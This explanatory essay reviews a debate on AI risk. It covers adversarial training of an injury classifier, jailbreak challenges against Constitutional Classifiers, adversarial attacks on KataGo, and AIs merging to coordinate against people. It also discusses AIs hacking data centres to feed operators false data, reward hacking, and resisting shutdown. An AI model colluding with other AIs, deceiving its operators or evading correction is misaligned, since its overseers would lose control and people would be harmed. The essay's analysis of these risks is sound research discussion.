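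On about 100,000 ordinary snippets, the final filter missed 2 of the 2,447 that contained an injury, but catching the rest meant rejecting about a quarter of the harmless ones. The filter had missed 2 before the adversarial training as well, but the training made it more resistant to attack. Contractors using the team's search tool needed 26 minutes on average to find a failure, up from 13.

Ziegler (2022, posting as dmz) later said in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the project "fell well short" of its target and that the team's first announcement had been too positive. After publication, a colleague took about 40 minutes to find a completion in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, to which the filter assigned a 0.10% probability of injury. So Erdil's summary, that they "just couldn't really get very far", was about right.

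The result is weaker evidence about AI in general. Redwood Research thought its own choices might explain it, since the models were small and the team had retrained only once while collecting examples with its best tools. It also pointed out that the filter failed because it didn't understand some sentences, and a model trying its best could fail in the same way. The catastrophes the team worried about most, such as an AI hacking its own data centre and feeding the operators false data, require a lot of skill, and a capable AI could avoid them simply by not doing such things. If that is right, very few random slips will be fatal, which puts us in the right-hand column of the table and favours Fernandez. This argument doesn't apply to an AI that has a reason to do such things.

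Later filters have done much better. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes filters that stop a chatbot from helping with chemical weapons and similar dangers. Testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions. When Anthropic put a later version online as a public challenge, four people got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Finding a failure now took many hours of work instead of minutes, but it was still possible.

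Erdil's remarks about Go have held up best. He first complained that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, makes "random" moves when it is far ahead. This exaggerates a real tendency to give away points, which arose because AlphaGo's training rewarded only winning. The fault did little harm and was easy to see, and developers can fix faults of that sort. Later programs such as KataGo also take the score into account. His second complaint was that AlphaGo can't handle artificial positions that never come up in normal play.

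Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) confirmed this for KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength, even though it didn't play Go well. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo didn't respond to the danger until it was too late. Human experts could learn this strategy and use it without a computer's help.

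KataGo was still superhuman against ordinary opponents, so its average performance did not reveal this weakness. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng and colleagues (2024) then tried training on positions of this kind, repeated rounds of adversarial training, and a different type of network. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained opponent.

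## Corporations, deals between AIs and the futures each speaker expected

KataGo and the injury filter each show faults in a single model. Erdil's first complaint about Grace's post was instead about how AIs would deal with each other. He raised it in reply to her final argument, which was about corporations.

### Why companies haven't destroyed the world

Grace rewrites the basic case for AI risk with "corporation" in place of "superhuman AI". In her version, corporations pursue goals because doing so is profitable. Nobody knows how to give a corporation a goal that fully matches human interests, and maximising revenue could be useful for a while and then ruinous. A large corporation can also do far more than any individual, so it would be expected to gradually take control of the future. She admits that a couple of the steps don't carry over, but she doesn't think they are essential. Since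 hardly anyone expects corporations to end the world, she concludes that the argument proves too much.

She expects people to answer that corporations consist of humans who can rein them in, or that corporations are not smart or coherent enough. She replies that the original argument then has to include this difference. If corporations are safe because they are incoherent, the case for AI risk needs a premise that AIs would be more coherent, and someone has to defend that premise.

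Erdil argued that corporations coordinate so badly, both internally and with one another, that he doesn't think they really maximise profit. He thought AIs with different goals could coordinate far better, and he saw danger in that. A world of ten countries that coordinated perfectly with one another would, he thought, also be pretty dangerous.

Jenner and Treutlein make a similar point in their reply to Grace. People in a corporation only partly share its aims, and poor coordination holds them back considerably. Jenner and Treutlein add that a corporation employs a small part of humanity and has no clear way to become more powerful than the rest. They think economic competition could end very badly in the long run, but that this would happen much more slowly than AI is improving.

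These are good answers, but they accept Grace's demand. They add a premise about coordination, which the basic case as she states it doesn't contain. She could have supplied it herself, since earlier in the post she guesses that AIs will be better than people at coordinating. The new premise also makes the argument easier to attack. If AIs turn out to coordinate about as badly as companies do, Erdil's reason for treating them differently fails, and only the point about scale remains.

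### How two AIs could merge

Erdil had in mind merging, in which two AIs replace themselves with one successor that pursues a weighted mix of their goals. Dai (2008) discussed the idea long before the conversation in *trade or merge?*, a mailing-list message that starts with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but take on more agency costs, the losses that arise when the people running a firm have interests of their own. Two AIs could avoid agency costs by building a third and giving it everything they own. Dai thought this might lead any society of AIs to merge voluntarily into one.

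Suppose that two AIs rate three possible outcomes as follows.

| Outcome | First AI | Second AI | Successor with equal weights | Successor with weights 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Q | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| R | 0 | 10 | 5 | 2 |

If the two AIs fight with even odds, they get P or R, which is worth 5 on average to each. A successor with equal weights chooses Q, which is worth 7 to each. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, it chooses P, which gives the second AI nothing it wants. The successor switches from Q to P when the first AI's weight passes 0.7, so the second AI would accept a weight below 0.3 only if it expected to lose the fight.

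Human preferences aren't in the table, and they don't affect the outcome unless someone gives them a weight or one of the AIs already cares about them. Suppose people rate P and R at 6 and Q at 0. If people have weight h and the AIs share the rest equally, P scores 5 + h and Q scores 7 − 7h. The successor therefore chooses Q, the worst outcome for people, if h is below a quarter.

Fixed weights are not always the best deal. Dai suggested averaging the AIs' beliefs as well as their goals. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) showed that this kind of averaging is inadequate when the parties disagree about the facts. The best joint policy evaluates each party's interests using that party's own beliefs, and over time it gives more weight to the party whose beliefs better predict what the machine observes.

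In the example, suppose the first AI is 90% sure that a new power source will work and the second is 90% sure that it won't. They could agree on P if it works and R if it doesn't. Each would then expect 9, more than the 7 from Q. A successor with averaged beliefs would put the chance at 50%, value this bet at 5 for each side, and choose Q. Under Critch's rule, if the power source works, the weights, which start equal, become 0.9 and 0.1, and the successor chooses P. *Servant of Many Masters*, a 2017 follow-up, derives fixed weights as the special case in which the parties share beliefs.

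This matters if people hope simply to join the deal. If an AI assigns 60% probability to each outcome that occurs and people assign it 50%, the AI's weight relative to theirs grows about 38-fold over 20 observations. People could prevent this by adopting the AI's forecasts beforehand, but only if they had good reason to think it was reporting its true beliefs, and finding such a reason is the ELK problem again.

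Dai saw two further consequences in a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019). First, AIs that merge don't need laws to keep peace among themselves. The economist Robin Hanson had hoped that robots would need such laws and would therefore respect people's property under them. Second, an AI that allows people to shut it down or change it seemingly couldn't merge with one that doesn't, so the safer design might lose out in competition.

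### Whether they could trust the deal

Fernandez agreed that binding deals between AIs would matter a lot, but he doubted that the first superintelligent AIs could make them. He expected these AIs to be giant neural networks that understood their own thinking about as badly as people understand theirs, and an AI that can't tell what its own goals are can't prove that it will keep a promise.

Erdil distinguished between an AI not knowing its goals and not knowing how to change them. He accepted that the first was a real problem, but two AIs that knew their goals and couldn't edit them could still train a new AI with a mix of both, then cease to exist. This is close to Dai's version, in which each side only has to check the new AI while it is being built. In a later forum discussion, someone proposed building the new AI in a place that both sides monitor and gradually transferring resources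 to it, so that neither side has to prove anything about itself.

Fernandez replied that if machine learning is the only way to make the successor, the two AIs face the same alignment problem that people do. Erdil thought the problem might be easier for them, because an AI may know how it was produced and be able to repeat the process, whereas people know of no process that produces an AI with human goals. The successor would also be the same kind of thing as its makers.

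Fernandez has the stronger argument here, at least for merging. An AI that repeats the process that made it gets something like itself, but the deal calls for a mixture of two AIs, and neither was made by a process that produces mixtures. Small errors could also be ruinous. If the AIs in the table agree on equal weights and training accidentally gives the first one 0.75, the successor chooses P and the second AI has given up everything and gets nothing in return. Monitoring the construction site wouldn't reveal the mistake, since watching a network train doesn't reveal its goals. Dai assumed in 2008 that checking a new AI would be fairly easy, which is more plausible for a program that somebody writes than for one that emerges from training.

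Erdil's proposal also fits poorly with his later doubt that training would produce a simple utility maximiser. Merging two goals "according to some weights" is simple if each AI has a utility function, and he introduced the proposal as working especially well for AIs that are goal-directed in Grace's sense. He did allow that the real protocol might be more complicated.

AIs could cooperate against people without merging. A commenter on Jenner and Treutlein's post thought this was the main question, and noted that AIs may have a lot in common, especially if they are copies of one another. But coordination is hard, particularly in secret. A modern soldier is far more powerful than an ancient one, yet no soldier can take over the world alone, and coups often fail because plotters who are already breaking promises have trouble trusting each other. The commenter added that it is therefore unclear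 whether making AIs more cooperative would make people safer.

One of the post's two authors expected AIs to collude eventually but didn't think the danger depended on it. The author thought people might own the whole economy on paper but find it harder and harder to get what they want from it, without noticing any AI break a law. The commenter wasn't sure this would be worse than the present, in which large companies sometimes trick their customers but life is still far better than in the Stone Age. The author replied that pursuing a rough measure of what people want can help up to a point and do harm beyond it. If that is right, Erdil's premise about coordination explains one way AIs could be worse than corporations, but the argument for risk could hold without it.

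### Three pictures of the future

Grace ends each of her objections with a sketch of how the world might look if that objection mattered. In one, AIs run traffic systems or try to make Walmart as profitable as possible, but none of them builds nanotechnology to manipulate people's brains, because they weren't designed to behave that way. In another, AIs work to increase Amazon's market share within the law, and people wonder whether they are buying too much. In a third, AIs want power badly but can't own property or vote, and the main danger is that they will persuade someone to give them power through moving speeches about being an oppressed minority.

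The AIs in these sketches have limited aims or limited power, and usually there are many of them. The sketches aren't forecasts, and they don't all end safely. In the one where human success depends on society, AIs might still take power in the long run. In another, demand is mostly for systems that transform inputs, like the image generator DALL-E. That sketch already looks dated, because AI companies now compete to sell agents that carry out long tasks on their own.

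Erdil expected gradual development too. He expected AIs to do what people wanted in most situations but occasionally make "very impactful" mistakes, and people might have to suffer huge losses or compromise with the AIs. Typically, some important human value would be distorted or given the wrong weight, which would corrupt civilisation. He thought this could be quite bad, but not as bad as extinction or a future with no value.

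Fernandez also expected a period with many AIs trained to do different things. He thought people or the AIs themselves would eventually build general consequentialists, systems that choose actions for their effects across every area of life. These would take over and coordinate so closely that they would in effect be one AI. Its goal would "rhyme with human goals" without being much like them. He would find the result horrible, though perhaps slightly more charming than a dead universe.

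Erdil argued that AIs could merge and Fernandez raised doubts, yet the future Fernandez expected depends on AIs becoming one. His views are consistent because his doubts were about the first superintelligences, and his forecast was about what happens eventually. Erdil's views are harder to reconcile, because he called easy coordination between AIs the big problem that Grace had overlooked, then described a typical failure that doesn't involve it.

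### If one AI leaps ahead

Both men said that Grace's post wouldn't convince someone who expects a fast takeoff. Erdil didn't see how anyone would escape a big disaster if the single leading AI had the wrong goals, and Fernandez agreed. That AI would have no others to merge with, and no one could hold it back. In Jenner and Treutlein's discussion with the commenter, this point limited how optimistic someone could be. A person who gives fast takeoff a 30% chance can apply the hope that AIs will keep working within human institutions to at most the other 70%.

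Progress has since been very fast. The evaluation organisation METR tracks it by time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post from early 2026, estimates that these horizons are growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicts that this growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027. Later in 2026, METR said the abilities that matter for AI research were rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

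This isn't a fast takeoff in Erdil's sense, because the trend runs through many successive models from several companies. But faster progress makes the same lead more valuable. A six-month lead gave a company's model about 1.7 times the time horizon of its rival's when horizons grew threefold a year, and gives it about 3.2 times at tenfold a year. People also have less time to notice and correct a problem before more capable models arrive, which counts against Grace's slower sketches. In one of them, AIs take several decades to account for most of the world's thinking, and by then humanity has had plenty of practice at dealing with their attempts to gain power.

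### What Erdil and Barnett have said since

Erdil and Barnett returned to many of these questions in an Epoch podcast from around spring 2025. Erdil admitted he had been too pessimistic about AI's progress in mathematics and about the revenue of the leading companies. He had shortened his forecast for an AI that could do any remote job only from 40 years to about 30, mainly because models were improving much more slowly at carrying out plans and adapting to changing circumstances than at mathematics. One of his examples was Anthropic's model Claude, which had learned how to play Pokémon from many online guides but still took about 72 hours to get out of one cave.

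The rapid growth of time horizons counts against this reason, because models couldn't complete longer and longer tasks without some ability to carry out a plan. 30 years now looks like a very long time, but the growth doesn't refute Erdil, because he was talking about ordinary competence at most jobs and benchmark tasks cover only a narrow part of the economy.

The discussion of conflict also has a different emphasis in the podcast. Barnett criticised people who imagine an AI coordinating perfectly with all its copies, and said that nothing in history resembled this. He and Erdil both complained that predictions of an AI takeover ignore what social scientists know about war. Nations with different aims usually do better by bargaining than by fighting, and they fight when they can't make believable commitments, disagree about who would win, or refuse to compromise over something sacred. Erdil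 added that an AI's attitude to risk may matter more than its goals. An AI that maximised the logarithm of the number of paperclips would refuse a 99% chance of ruling the universe if the other 1% meant no paperclips, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. This is reassuring only if leaving people in charge is safe for the AI, since an AI that expects them to shut it down has no safe choice.

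In 2022 Erdil worried that AIs would be too good at making deals, whereas the danger here is that somebody can't make one. Both problems could occur together, which would be especially bad. AIs might be able to make binding commitments to each other, by merging or by inspecting one another, while people couldn't check an AI's promises and AIs had no reason to trust people's.

By November 2025 Erdil and Barnett were at Mechanize, an AI company. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticize Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people will get only one try at aligning a superintelligence, because afterwards it will be strong enough to kill them if they got it wrong. Barnett and colleagues reply that there is no sharp line between before and after. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down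 but can't take over the world. They say AIs will pass through the same middle ground, where people can observe problems and fix them. They think the most plausible future risks already have precedents, such as flattery and reward hacking.

That last point is close to what Erdil expected in 2022, when he thought training on human approval would select for looking good. The comparison with Microsoft is more surprising, because it brings back Grace's analogy between AIs and corporations, which Erdil had rejected because AIs would coordinate so much better. The essay uses Microsoft only to show that something can be powerful without being all-powerful, so it doesn't strictly contradict him, but it leaves out the difference in coordination, which he once called the big problem with her post.

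The same difference matters in an analogy that the essay dismisses. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AIs to captive dragons and say that how slowly they grow hardly matters, because once mature "they will all look at each other and nod and then roast you". Barnett and colleagues answer that dragons don't exist, and that OpenAI made its models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them and fixing what went wrong. That is evidence about how well people can correct one model at a time, but the analogy concerns what many AIs might do together.
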